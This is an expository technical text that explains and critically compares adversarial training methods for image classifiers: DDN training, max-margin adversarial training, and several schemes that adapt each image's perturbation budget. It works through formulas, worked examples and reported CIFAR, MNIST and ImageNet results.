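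Rony and colleagues don't specify what the network trains on when DDN finds no adversarial example. If the code fell back on the original image, the network would get no adversarial training from that image in that step. Such failures are probably rare, because in their attacks on ordinary networks, DDN with 100 iterations found adversarial examples for every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image and for 99.6% of ImageNet images.

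### Results against the Mądry networks

Rony and colleagues compared their networks with adversarially trained networks downloaded from the GitHub page of Mądry's group. They measured robust accuracy with Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and 1,000-iteration DDN combined.

| Dataset and ℓ2 budget | Ordinary training | Mądry network | DDN training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.5 | 40.8% | 67.3% | 87.2% |
| MNIST, 2.0 | 9.2% | 38.6% | 74.8% |
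| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 0.1% | 56.1% | 67.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 0% | 24.4% | 39.9% |

The DDN-trained networks did better at every budget that Rony and colleagues plotted. Their clean accuracy was also higher, at 99.0% against 98.5% on MNIST and 89.0% against 87.3% on CIFAR-10.

The DDN-trained CIFAR-10 network doesn't seem to have learned to resist only DDN. At a budget of 0.5, its accuracy was 67.9% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss and search method, and 68.0% under DDN. Both attacks follow gradients, however, so the similar results don't rule out gradient masking, for which AutoAttack is a stronger test.

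Some of the larger perturbations on MNIST changed the digit itself. In one example, the altered image of a 0 looked like a 6, so the network's new prediction was arguably correct. On CIFAR-10, most adversarial examples still resembled the original image. Every network also had some adversarial examples very close to the original.

### Was the comparison fair?

Rony and colleagues don't say which norm the downloaded networks were trained for. The CIFAR-10 network was very likely trained for ℓ∞, because its clean accuracy of 87.3% matches that of the large network that Mądry and colleagues trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The paper gives less evidence about which norm was used for the MNIST network.

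If so, the CIFAR-10 comparison favours DDN, because it uses only ℓ2 attacks to compare an ℓ2-trained network with an ℓ∞-trained one. The clean accuracies are also hard to compare, since training on ℓ∞ perturbations, which this test doesn't use, may have lowered the Mądry network's accuracy. Those perturbations can also have an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74, while DDN training caps the norm at 1.

The Mądry network was also larger. It was a modified Wide ResNet 34-10, which has more layers than the DDN network and five residual blocks in each group instead of four. Larger networks tend to fit attacked images better, so this difference probably didn't help DDN. The 200 epochs of ordinary training might have improved the DDN network's accuracy on clean images, but Rony and colleagues didn't test a CIFAR-10 network trained on DDN examples from the start.

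Sampling error is a smaller concern. The results appear to come from 1,000 test images per dataset, as in the attack experiments, because the figures for the ordinary MNIST network are the same in both. With that many images, the 11.5-percentage-point gap on CIFAR-10 is about five standard errors.

A fair control would be the same Wide ResNet 28-10, trained normally for the same 200 epochs and then for 30 epochs with ℓ2 PGD at a budget of 1. Rony and colleagues don't report one. Their results are good evidence that DDN training makes a network robust to ℓ2 attacks, but the advantage over the Mądry network could come mostly from training for the ℓ2 norm. We can't tell from these results whether the closest adversarial examples are better training data than ℓ2 PGD examples.

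### The 2018 challenge and later attacks

Rony and Hafemann also tested DDN training in an independent competition where attackers couldn't see the defending networks' weights. Their entry, described in *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge*, was a ResNeXt-50 network that they pretrained on ImageNet and then trained with DDN on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 photographs. The norm cap was again 1. The network came third among the defences, which supports the claim that the method works on more varied images than those in CIFAR-10. However, we can't tell from the ranking how much of the result was due to DDN rather than the architecture or the pretraining.

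Their attack took first place in the untargeted category, where any wrong label counts as a success. It used several networks, some trained with DDN, as stand-ins for the hidden target. For each stand-in, it took one direction from the loss gradient and another from DDN, and searched along both for the target's decision boundary. It then refined the best result with a second attack, which doesn't need gradients.

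DDN handles only the ℓ2 norm, so methods that train for ℓ∞ robustness need a different minimum-norm attack, such as FAB, which DyART uses. MMA can use DDN for ℓ2, but Ding and colleagues built their own attack, which runs PGD and then searches along the direction it finds.

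## Max-margin adversarial training (MMA)

Rony and colleagues trained on the closest adversarial examples because they expected this to push the decision boundary away. Ding and colleagues started from the margin and derived a training loss that increases it. Their method, max-margin adversarial training (MMA), appeared at ICLR in 2020.

### The objective

MMA treats an image differently depending on whether the network currently classifies it correctly:

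minimise over θ: Σ max(0, d_max − d(xᵢ, yᵢ)) over the correctly classified images + β · Σ L(θ, xⱼ, yⱼ) over the misclassified images

The first sum is a hinge that adds up how far each correctly classified image's margin falls short of the hinge threshold d_max. With d_max = 1, margins of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 contribute 0.8, 0.4 and 0. The second sum is the ordinary classification loss that margin methods need for misclassified images. The constant β balances the two sums.

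Increasing any margin below d_max by 0.1 lowers the objective by 0.1, whether the margin is close to zero or close to d_max. The objective therefore gives no extra weight to hard examples that the network classifies correctly.

In MMA, the user chooses the hinge threshold d_max instead of a perturbation budget ε. Training with a budget of ε penalises the network for every image it can't defend at that distance, and the penalty grows with the loss at the attacked point. MMA tries to increase each image's margin until it reaches d_max. An image that can never reach this threshold keeps contributing to the objective, but MMA trains on it with a perturbation whose length equals the image's current margin.

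### The soft logit margin

The logit margin compares the true class with its strongest rival. When a different class becomes the strongest rival, the gradient of the logit margin jumps, and the gradient also ignores every class except those two. Ding and colleagues found that this made training unstable. They replaced the highest rival logit with a smooth approximation, which gives the soft logit margin:

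φ_s(x) = f_y(x) − log Σ exp(f_j(x)), summing over all classes j other than y

The new term is at least as large as the highest rival logit and exceeds it by at most log(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. With φ for the ordinary logit margin, this means that

φ − log(K − 1) ≤ φ_s ≤ φ

The soft logit margin φ_s is zero exactly when the network gives the true class a probability of 1/2, because exp(φ_s) is the ratio of the true class's probability to that of all the other classes combined. The inputs where this happens form a soft boundary. Suppose the true class has a logit of 3, three rivals have logits of 2, and the remaining logits are too low to matter. The logit margin is 1, so the network classifies the image correctly. But φ_s is 3 − (2 + log 3), or about −0.1, so the true class has a probability of only 0.475 and the image is past the soft boundary.

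The distance to the soft boundary is a lower bound on the margin. Another class can tie with the true class only if the true class's probability is at most 1/2. If that probability starts above 1/2, any perturbation that changes the prediction must reach the soft boundary. So when MMA increases this distance, it raises a guaranteed minimum for the margin.

With two classes, the soft boundary and the decision boundary are the same. With ten classes, the logit margin at the soft boundary can be anywhere from 0 to log 9 (about 2.2). It is close to 0 when only one incorrect class has a substantial probability, and it reaches log 9 when all nine incorrect classes are equally likely. The distance between the two boundaries depends on both this margin and how quickly the logits change between them.

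### From the soft margin to cross-entropy

The cross-entropy loss is a function of the soft logit margin alone:

L = −log p_y = log(1 + exp(−φ_s))

where p_y is the probability of the true class. Differentiating with respect to the weights gives

∇θL = −(1 − p_y) ∇θφ_s

A gradient step that lowers the cross-entropy therefore points in the same direction as one that raises φ_s. By the margin gradient, raising φ_s at the closest point on the soft boundary moves that boundary away from the image. MMA can therefore use the standard classification loss at this point, and its loss becomes

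L_MMA = Σ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ*, yᵢ) over correctly classified images with margins below d_max + Σ L(θ, xⱼ, yⱼ) over misclassified images

Here δᵢ* is the shortest perturbation that reaches the soft boundary. The constant β no longer appears because both sums now use cross-entropy with equal weight.

At the soft boundary p_y is 1/2, so the cross-entropy there is log 2, or about 0.69, for every image throughout training. A weight update lowers the loss at the old boundary point, but the next attack finds a new boundary point where the loss is log 2 again. The first sum is therefore log 2 times the number of correctly classified images whose margins are below d_max. It stays constant while those margins grow and falls only when some of them pass d_max. The loss curve can be flat even when training is making progress, so tracking that progress requires measuring the margins directly.

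The factor 1 − p_y in the gradient is also 1/2 at every boundary point. In fixed-budget training it ranges from nearly 0, for images that easily withstand the attack, to nearly 1, for images that the attack pushes far into another class. Ignoring differences in ∇θφ_s, an image that cannot withstand the full budget can therefore get up to twice as much weight in fixed-budget training as it would at its soft boundary. An image that easily withstands the budget gets very little weight in fixed-budget training, whereas MMA gives it a factor of 1/2 until its margin reaches d_max.

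### Finding the boundary with AN-PGD

To find δ* during training, Ding and colleagues built an attack called adaptive norm PGD (AN-PGD). It first runs PGD with some initial budget, then keeps the direction of the resulting perturbation and varies only its length. If the model still classifies the perturbed image correctly, AN-PGD searches outward, up to 1.05 times d_max. Otherwise, it searches inward, towards the original image. Both searches use bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval that contains the boundary. After ten halvings, the error in length is at most about a thousandth of d_max.

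The bisection is accurate along the PGD direction, but the nearest part of the boundary may lie in another. The result therefore depends on the PGD direction, which depends on the initial budget. The ideal budget is the distance to the soft boundary. Within a ball of that radius, the closest boundary point has the highest loss, so a perfect PGD attack would find it. With a larger budget, PGD may move toward a more distant part of the boundary where the loss rises higher.

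MMA approaches the ideal budget by storing the length that AN-PGD finds for each image and using it as the initial budget the next time that image comes up. A one-dimensional, two-class example shows how this can correct an error. Suppose the logit margin is 2 at the image. To the right, it falls by 2 per unit of distance and reaches zero at distance 1. To the left, it stays at 2 for one unit, then falls by 8 per unit and reaches zero at distance 1.25. With a budget of 2, the logit margin is −2 at the right-hand limit and −6 at the left-hand limit, so a perfect PGD attack would go left and the bisection would return 1.25. With a budget of 1.25, the logit margin is −0.5 at the right-hand limit and zero at the left-hand limit, so PGD goes right and the bisection returns the true margin of 1.

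The same argument holds in higher dimensions. If the weights didn't change and PGD always found the point of highest loss, the stored length would keep shrinking as long as a closer boundary point existed. In practice, PGD takes only ten steps and the weights change many times between visits to an image, so the stored length is only a good starting guess.

### One training step

Before training, MMA gives every image the same small stored length. Each minibatch then goes through these steps:

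1. The network classifies the unaltered images, and the algorithm separates the correctly classified images from the misclassified ones.
2. For each correctly classified image, PGD runs for ten steps with the stored length as its budget.
3. Bisection along the PGD direction finds a point on the boundary.
4. The algorithm stores the length of this new perturbation for the next epoch.
5. If the length is below d_max, the perturbed image joins the training batch. Otherwise the algorithm drops it.
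6. The algorithm combines the losses and updates the weights.

The combined loss in the last step is

1/3 × the cross-entropy of all unaltered images + 2/3 × L_MMA

Ding and colleagues settled on these weights after trying several pairs. Since L_MMA already includes the unaltered loss of misclassified images, those images get the full weight of 1:

| Current state of the image | Weight on the unaltered image | Weight on the boundary point |
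|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 1 | none |
| Correct, measured margin below d_max | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Correct, measured margin at or above d_max | 1/3 | 0 |

An image whose margin exceeds d_max therefore still has a small influence on training through its ordinary loss. Reducing this loss raises the probability of the true class at the image itself, which may or may not move the decision boundary.

The search limit is 1.05 times d_max so that AN-PGD can detect when an image has passed the d_max threshold. If the search finds no boundary, the bisection ends at this limit and the algorithm drops the perturbed image. At the next visit, PGD attacks the image with that full limit as its budget. If the boundary has moved back within d_max and the attack finds it, the image is included in the boundary loss again.

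The first step splits images by the network's prediction, while the bisection looks for the soft boundary. The network classifies a few images correctly with a probability below 1/2, so they count as correct in the split but are already past the soft boundary. If PGD changes the prediction for such an image, the bisection finds only points past the soft boundary and should end close to the original. Training then treats the image much like a misclassified one.

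### One image over two epochs

The numbers in this example are invented. The image shows a cat, the norm is ℓ∞, and all distances are in units of 1/255. The hinge threshold is 8, so the search limit is 8.4. The image's stored length is 2.

In the first epoch, the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.80 on the unaltered image, for a cross-entropy of 0.22. PGD with a budget of 2 lowers the probability to 0.62. The prediction is still correct, so AN-PGD searches outward between 2 and 8.4. The first two midpoints, 5.2 and 3.6, are past the boundary. At 2.8 the prediction is still correct, but 3.2 is past the boundary. After ten halvings, the search settles at 3.1. This is below 8, so the perturbed image joins the batch, and the algorithm stores 3.1. The cat's contribution to the combined loss is 0.22/3 + 2 × 0.69/3, or about 0.54.

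By the second epoch, the probability of the correct class on the unaltered image has risen to 0.85, and the image's cross-entropy has dropped to 0.16. PGD now starts with a budget of 3.1, but the boundary has moved, so the attack only lowers the probability to 0.58. The outward search ends at 4.4, which makes the measured margin about 40% larger than before. The cat now contributes about 0.52 to the loss. The boundary part is still 0.46, so the small drop comes entirely from the unaltered image.

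Updates for other images could instead have moved the boundary closer to the cat image. PGD with a budget of 3.1 would then have changed the prediction, and AN-PGD would have searched between 0 and 3.1. If the measured length later reaches 8, the cat image contributes only a third of its ordinary cross-entropy.

### What a training step costs

Fixed-budget training with ten PGD steps needs eleven forward and backward passes per batch, ten for the attack and one for the weight update. MMA needs the same ten for its PGD attack, then ten forward passes for the bisection. Its update takes two forward and backward passes because it trains on both the unaltered images and the boundary points. The forward pass on the unaltered images can also be used to split the batch.

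As a rule of thumb, a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass. By that count, an MMA update takes as much compute as 46 forward passes and a fixed-budget update as much as 33, so MMA needs about 40% more. However, PGD only needs the gradient with respect to the image, and a backward pass that skips the weight gradients takes about as much compute as a forward pass. The totals are then 36 and 23, so MMA needs nearly 60% more. Both estimates assume that every image goes through the whole procedure. MMA doesn't attack misclassified images or train on boundary points beyond d_max, so the real difference could be smaller.

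On the same assumptions, an update with 100 iterations of DDN takes about six times as much computation as an MMA update. The total computation also depends on the number of epochs. Rony and colleagues used DDN for only the last 30 epochs on CIFAR-10, while MMA starts from random weights and runs its attack throughout training. MMA's additional memory use is negligible because it stores only one extra number per training image.

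### Why MMA also trains on unaltered images

L_MMA alone does little to raise the network's confidence in an image that it already classifies correctly, because the loss applies only at the boundary point, where the true class's probability is 1/2 by definition. The probability at the image itself could be only slightly higher, so the loss can be almost flat between the two points. Ding and colleagues observed this flatness, and the extra loss on unaltered images counters it by pushing the probability there towards 1. The loss then rises from near zero at the image to 0.69 at the boundary, which gives PGD a clearer slope to follow.

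They tested the effect of the extra loss by training networks on CIFAR-10 with and without it. OMMA-32 (the O stands for "only") used L_MMA alone, and MMA-32 used the combined loss, both with an ℓ∞ hinge threshold of 32/255. The first test was a white-box PGD attack, which uses the gradients of the network under attack. The second added transfer attacks, which apply perturbations computed on other networks. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255.

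| Network | White-box PGD | White-box PGD and transfer attacks | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMMA-32 | 53.70% | 46.31% | 7.39 |
| MMA-32 | 50.20% | 47.18% | 3.02 |

A perfect white-box attack would find an adversarial example wherever one exists within the budget, so adding transfer attacks would not lower accuracy further. The 7.39-point drop means that white-box PGD missed adversarial examples for at least that share of the test images, while perturbations from other networks succeeded on them. This is a sign of gradient masking. White-box PGD alone would also have ranked the two networks in the wrong order, with OMMA-32 ahead by 3.5 points.

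The same weakness affects training, since AN-PGD relies on a white-box PGD attack with only ten steps.

The extra loss raised robust accuracy modestly, from 21.14% for OMMA-32 to 22.51% for MMA-32, averaged over eight budgets from 4/255 to 32/255 with transfer attacks included. Although the extra loss was computed on unaltered images, accuracy on them was lower with it, at about 84% for MMA-32 and 86% for OMMA-32, plausibly because the better training attack made the task harder and lowered clean accuracy more than the extra loss raised it. MMA-32's robust accuracy still fell by 3.02 points when transfer attacks were added, so the extra loss reduced white-box PGD's overestimate of robustness but didn't eliminate it.

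### How MMA differs from DDN training

MMA and DDN training both lower the cross-entropy at an approximation of the closest adversarial example, but the procedures differ in several ways.

| | DDN training | MMA |
|---|---|---|
| Norms | ℓ2 | ℓ2 and ℓ∞ |
| Start of each search | The same radius of 1 for every image | The image's stored length |
| Target of the search | A misclassified point | A point where the true class has probability 1/2 |
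| Image with a margin above the threshold | Trains on a perturbation shortened to the cap | Drops the perturbed image |
| No adversarial example found | Not specified | Treats the margin as larger than d_max |
| Loss on unaltered images | None during DDN training | Part of every update |

The difference in norms comes from the attacks. Unlike DDN, AN-PGD can use any norm for which PGD has a step and a projection, because its bisection changes only the length of the perturbation.

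The difference between a norm cap and a hinge affects images with large margins. For images with margins beyond the cap, DDN training works much like fixed-budget training, which Ding and colleagues analysed in terms of margins. Lowering the loss at the attacked point moves the surface of inputs that have that point's original loss away from the image. If the network still classifies the point correctly, this surface lies in front of the decision boundary, so its distance from the image is a lower bound on the margin. DDN training therefore continues to raise a lower bound on these images' margins, although the effect weakens as the network becomes more confident at the capped point. MMA applies only the ordinary loss to such images, so its boundary losses all come from images with measured margins below d_max.

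By the same analysis, fixed-budget training has a weakness on images with small margins. If the attack pushes such an image past the decision boundary, the surface lies beyond the boundary too. Its distance is then an upper bound on the margin, and raising it doesn't guarantee that the margin grows. DDN training and MMA both avoid this problem when their attacks find the closest point, because they then train at the boundary or just past it.

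A failed attack matters more in MMA than in fixed-budget training. If PGD doesn't change the prediction in fixed-budget training, the network still trains on the perturbed image. But if MMA's outward search reaches its limit without changing the prediction, the image contributes no adversarial loss for that epoch, even if the search failed only because PGD followed a bad direction.

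## Schemes that adapt the perturbation budget to each example

MMA stores a perturbation length for each image, but uses it only as the starting budget for its next search on that image. Other schemes use a per-image length as the training budget itself, and train on whatever PGD finds within it. They set this budget from the progress of the attack, a number stored in earlier epochs, or the network's confidence in the unaltered image.

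### A budget that grows during the attack

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, trained networks against attacks that move brightness between nearby pixels. They measured these perturbations with the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest possible sum, over all the brightness moved to turn one image into the other, of the amount moved times the distance it moves. If an image's pixel values sum to one, a radius of 0.1 lets the attacker move 10% of the total brightness by one pixel.

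One scheme avoids choosing a single training budget by letting the radius grow during each attack. On CIFAR-10, PGD starts with a radius of 0.01 and multiplies it by 1.5 every five steps. It stops at the first adversarial example, or after 50 steps, when the radius has reached 0.38. (On MNIST, the radius starts at 0.1 and grows by a factor of 1.4 each time, up to 2.1.) The network then trains on the perturbed image. Each epoch starts again from the smallest radius, so the scheme stores nothing between epochs.

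This amounts to a rough minimum-norm attack. If PGD always found an adversarial example when one existed within the radius, each success would come just after a failure at two-thirds of that radius, so the adversarial example would be at most 1.5 times as far away as the closest one. In practice the ratio can be larger, because five steps of PGD may miss an adversarial example at the smaller radius.

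Wong and colleagues worried that a network trained at a single budget might lose much of its robustness if an attacker slightly exceeded that budget. They expected a range of budgets to prevent this, and the early stop to avoid training on adversarial examples that the network could never learn to resist.

Attacking with a growing radius takes no more computation than 50 PGD steps at a fixed radius, and less when the attack succeeds early. The projection is the slowest part and typically took 30 to 40 iterations of about 0.02 seconds each for 100 images on a Titan X GPU. At that rate, a CIFAR-10 epoch that used all 50 steps would take four to six hours.

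At a radius of 0.1, an ordinary ResNet-18 kept 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the adversarially trained one kept 76%. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 94.7% to 80.7%. The test attack also used a growing radius, but with up to 400 steps. Wong and colleagues didn't train a network at a fixed radius for comparison, so we can't tell how much the growing budget contributed.

### Stopping PGD soon after the boundary

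Friendly adversarial training also stops an attack early, but keeps the usual fixed limit ε. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, replaced the search for the highest loss with

minimise L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, subject to L(θ, x + δ, y) − min_j L(θ, x + δ, j) ≥ ρ

With cross-entropy, the constraint requires the logit margin at x + δ to be at most −ρ, so the network must misclassify the perturbed image with some confidence. Among the perturbations that meet this constraint, the method chooses the one with the lowest loss. If no perturbation within ε changes the prediction, it chooses the one with the highest loss, as in standard adversarial training. This objective minimises the loss, whereas a minimum-norm attack minimises the distance from x.

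Zhang and colleagues approximate the solution by running PGD for at most K steps and stopping τ steps after the prediction first becomes wrong. Setting τ = K gives ordinary PGD. With τ = 0, the attack stops as soon as the label changes and leaves images that the network already misclassifies unchanged.

This gives each image its own effective budget. With steps of 2/255, for example, an image whose predicted label changes after two steps has moved by at most 4/255 in ℓ∞, even if ε is 8/255. As the network becomes more robust, PGD needs more steps to change the predicted label, so training starts with weak attacks and moves to stronger ones.

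Zhang and colleagues argue that full-strength PGD pushes images deep into the region of another class, where the perturbed images of the two classes mix and the network can hardly fit both. They first trained an eight-layer convolutional network on unaltered images from two CIFAR-10 classes, then plotted the outputs of its seventh layer in two dimensions. The two classes overlapped heavily for images from 20-step PGD, but much less when PGD stopped at the first wrong prediction. We should expect roughly this from weaker perturbations, and the result doesn't show whether the stronger ones make the final network worse.

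They also prove that the sum of their loss and the ordinary loss on unaltered images is an upper bound on the share of images with an adversarial example within ε. The bound is tighter than one based on the highest loss, although minimising a tighter bound doesn't necessarily give a more robust network.

The method stores nothing and saves gradient computations whenever it stops early. Zhang and colleagues report higher clean accuracy than with conventional adversarial training, competitive robust accuracy, and successful training with larger values of ε. They conclude that a model can be robust without losing clean accuracy. That seems too strong, since "competitive" robust accuracy may still be somewhat lower. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) uses the method in its experiments because of its trade-off between clean and robust accuracy,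 and because it works on both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) combines the early stop (τ = 2) with a penalty that grows as the true class's probability on the attacked image falls. Because the perturbation budget and the loss weight are set separately, a vulnerable image can get both a short perturbation and a heavy penalty.

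### Instance adaptive adversarial training

Instance adaptive adversarial training (IAAT), the method of Balaji and colleagues, stores one budget per training image. Once per epoch, it updates that budget as follows:

1. Run PGD with the stored budget plus γ. If the network still classifies the image correctly, propose this larger budget.
2. Otherwise, run PGD with the stored budget. If the network now classifies the image correctly, propose no change.
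3. If this attack succeeds too, propose the stored budget minus γ.
4. Move the stored budget a fraction β of the way to the proposal.

On CIFAR-10, γ is 1.9/255 and β is 0.1, so a budget changes by at most 0.19/255 per epoch. (The paper's main text describes a simpler rule that adds or subtracts γ itself.) The network then trains on a new PGD example made with the updated budget. If it misclassifies an image without an attack, it trains on the unaltered image.

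As written, the algorithm runs one or two attacks to choose the budget and another to train, so it needs two to three times as many PGD steps as fixed-budget training. On ImageNet, Balaji and colleagues reduced the extra computation by using 10 steps to choose the budget and 30 to train. Training a ResNet-50 still took 92 hours on 64 V100 GPUs.

IAAT needs a warm-up because an untrained network's predictions are random, so PGD almost always succeeds and the budgets shrink quickly. Balaji and colleagues therefore used a uniform budget of 8/255 for the first 5 epochs on ResNet-18 and the first 10 on Wide ResNet 32-10. Without the warm-up, the ResNet-18 had higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 (89.62% against 87.26%) but lower accuracy under 1,000-step PGD (38.08% against 41.16%).

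The next table compares IAAT with fixed-budget training at 8/255. Robust accuracy is under 1,000-step PGD at the same budget.

| Dataset and network | Clean, fixed budget | Clean, IAAT | Robust, fixed budget | Robust, IAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20% | 87.26% | 42.36% | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 86.85% | 91.34% | 44.84% | 46.54% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11% | 63.90% | 19.91% | 17.11% |
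| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 59.58% | 68.80% | 25.49% | 24.36% |

IAAT raised clean accuracy by 4 to 9 percentage points and changed robust accuracy by less than 3. Elsewhere in the paper, the clean accuracy of the CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet is 90.67%. A smaller fixed budget would also raise clean accuracy, so Balaji and colleagues trained CIFAR networks at fixed budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, in steps of 1/255. IAAT gave a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than any of these networks.

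IAAT's average budget settled at about 11/255, so it isn't simply gentler than fixed-budget training. But it also leaves misclassified images unaltered, which could raise clean accuracy by itself. Balaji and colleagues don't report results for a fixed-budget network trained with only that change.

The ImageNet baseline used a fixed budget of 16/255. IAAT's budgets started at the same value and could fall as low as 4/255. The test attacks had to make the model predict a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any misclassification. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-152 under 1,000-step PGD.

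| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 57.26% | 56.77% | 54.75% | 49.86% | 40.40% |
| IAAT | 67.44% | 65.97% | 59.28% | 45.01% | 27.85% |

IAAT was better at small budgets and worse at large ones, and the two smaller ResNets showed the same pattern. A network trained with a fixed budget of, say, 8/255 might have shown a similar shift. The ImageNet experiments did not include such a network for comparison, so their results are weaker evidence for individual budgets than the CIFAR results are.

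### Customized adversarial training

Customized adversarial training (CAT; Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) updates each image's budget with very little extra computation. Every image starts with a budget of zero. In each epoch, PGD attacks the image with the stored budget plus η. If the attack fails, the stored budget rises by η, up to a cap of 8/255; otherwise it stays the same. In both cases the network trains on the perturbed image from this attack, so CAT needs no extra PGD runs. It stores only one number per image.

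Cheng and colleagues set η to 0.005, or 1.275/255. An image that withstands every attack therefore reaches the cap in seven epochs. CAT never lowers a stored budget, even if later updates make the image more vulnerable.

To compare CAT with IAAT, suppose an easy image has an ℓ∞ margin of 12/255 and a hard image has a margin of 3/255. Assume that PGD finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, and that the margins don't change. The table shows the stored budgets over five epochs in units of 1/255, with IAAT starting just after its warm-up.

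| Epoch | IAAT, easy image | IAAT, hard image | CAT, easy image | CAT, hard image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.00 | 8.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8.19 | 7.81 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 8.38 | 7.62 | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| 3 | 8.57 | 7.43 | 3.83 | 2.55 |
| 4 | 8.76 | 7.24 | 5.10 | 2.55 |
| 5 | 8.95 | 7.05 | 6.38 | 2.55 |

In its first epoch, IAAT attacks the hard image with budgets of 9.9 and 8. Both attacks succeed, so it moves the budget a tenth of the way from 8 to 6.1, which gives 7.81. The budget would take 27 epochs to fall below the image's margin. Until then, PGD pushes the hard image across the boundary, much as in fixed-budget training.

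CAT raises the hard image's budget twice. In the third epoch the attack at 3.83 succeeds, so the stored budget stays at 2.55. The network keeps training on perturbations of up to 3.83, just beyond the margin.

Real margins change during training. CAT starts with an untrained network, so an image's budget may stay at zero until the network learns to classify it.

### Budget-dependent labels in CAT

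CAT also changes the training label. With ordinary labels, the network should give the true class a probability of 1 even after an attack. Cheng and colleagues object that for an image on the boundary between two classes, a perfect classifier would give each class a probability of 1/2. They therefore use the label

ỹ = (1 − cε)y + cε·u

Here y puts all the probability on the true class, u is a random probability vector, and ε is the image's own budget. (The pseudocode has a different formula, which produces a vector whose entries generally don't sum to 1.) With c = 10, the true class's target probability averages about 0.72 at a budget of 8/255 and 0.91 at 2.55/255.

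An easy image therefore gets a softer label than a hard one. This doesn't quite follow from the boundary argument. If each image's budget matched its margin, PGD would move every image to the boundary, and they would all need equally soft labels.

Cheng and colleagues tested one version of CAT with cross-entropy and another that adds a loss on the logit margin. On CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet, they reported these accuracies at 8/255, with 20-step attacks on the CAT networks:

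| Training | Clean | PGD | Carlini–Wagner loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 87.30% | 52.68% | 50.73% |
| CAT, cross-entropy | 93.48% | 73.38% | 61.88% |
| CAT, mixed loss | 89.61% | 73.16% | 71.67% |

These gains look overstated. PGD raises the cross-entropy, while the Carlini–Wagner attack lowers the logit margin. Switching from PGD to Carlini–Wagner lowered the cross-entropy version's accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, compared with about 2 for the fixed-budget network. Adding the logit margin to the training loss removed most of the gap. This suggests gradient masking, with each version resisting mainly attacks that match its training loss.

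Cheng and colleagues present three checks for gradient masking. Running PGD for up to 500 steps lowered accuracy by only about 2 points, but extra steps don't strengthen the attack if the gradients are misleading. The CAT network also kept 88.66% accuracy under attacks transferred from ordinary networks. Those attacks were too weak to be a useful test, since the fixed-budget network kept 85.84%, close to its clean accuracy. Finally, they take CAT's low, smooth loss surface as evidence of robustness, although a flat loss surface can also cause gradient masking.

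They also tested the two parts of CAT separately, using VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Neither individual budgets nor label smoothing alone raised robust accuracy much above standard adversarial training, but combining them raised it considerably. So individual budgets alone don't explain CAT's results. Label smoothing may have helped mainly by making PGD less effective.

Cheng and colleagues describe IAAT as CAT without the label smoothing. But the two methods also have different budget rules, because IAAT can lower a budget or raise it above 8/255. The ablation is therefore only indirect evidence about IAAT.

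### Budgets from the network's confidence

Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, dropped both the search and the stored budgets. Their main rule uses the probability gap g, which is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any other class on the unaltered image:

ε_i = exp(αg) × 8/255

The gap ranges from −1 to 1. With α = 0.58, their choice for CIFAR-10, the budgets can range from 4.5/255 to 14.3/255. A second rule replaces g with a measure of how far the other probabilities lie from that of the true class:

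s = √( Σ_k (p_k − p_y)² / C )

where C is the number of classes. Both rules need only one extra forward pass per batch. They are cheaper than a search for the boundary but less direct, since a network can be very confident about an image that is close to the boundary.

The two rules treat vulnerable images differently. The table shows the budgets, in units of 1/255, that each rule produces for four kinds of ten-class prediction, using the paper's values of α (0.58 for the gap rule and 0.62 for the spread rule).

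| Prediction on the unaltered image | Gap rule | Spread rule |
|---|---|---|
| Certain and correct | 14.3 | 14.4 |
| Tie between the true class and one other | 8.0 | 10.6 |
| All ten classes equally likely | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Certain and wrong | 4.5 | 9.7 |

The gap rule gives every misclassified image a budget below 8/255. The spread rule never sets a budget below 8/255, so its attacks on misclassified images are at least as strong as those in fixed-budget training. It gives confidently misclassified images larger budgets than images on which the model is completely uncertain.

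Fakorede and colleagues trained for 80 epochs with a budget of 4/255 and used these rules only for the last 30 epochs. With a Wide ResNet 34-10 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose from 51.92% with fixed-budget training to 54.16% with the gap rule and 54.08% with the spread rule. Clean accuracy stayed close to 86%. With a ResNet-18, the gap rule raised AutoAttack accuracy from 45.94% to 49.73% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and from 17.91% to 19.75% on Tiny ImageNet.

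The long warm-up could account for some of the gain. Without it, the gap rule kept most of its gain in robustness, reaching 53.87% under AutoAttack, but clean accuracy fell from 86.85% to 84.39%. The results for smaller values of α also suggest that the warm-up contributes. With α = 0.1, every budget lies between 7.2/255 and 8.8/255, which is nearly fixed-budget training after the warm-up. That network reached 88.93% clean accuracy and 51.67% under AutoAttack. Increasing α to 0.58 raised robust accuracy by 2.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points.

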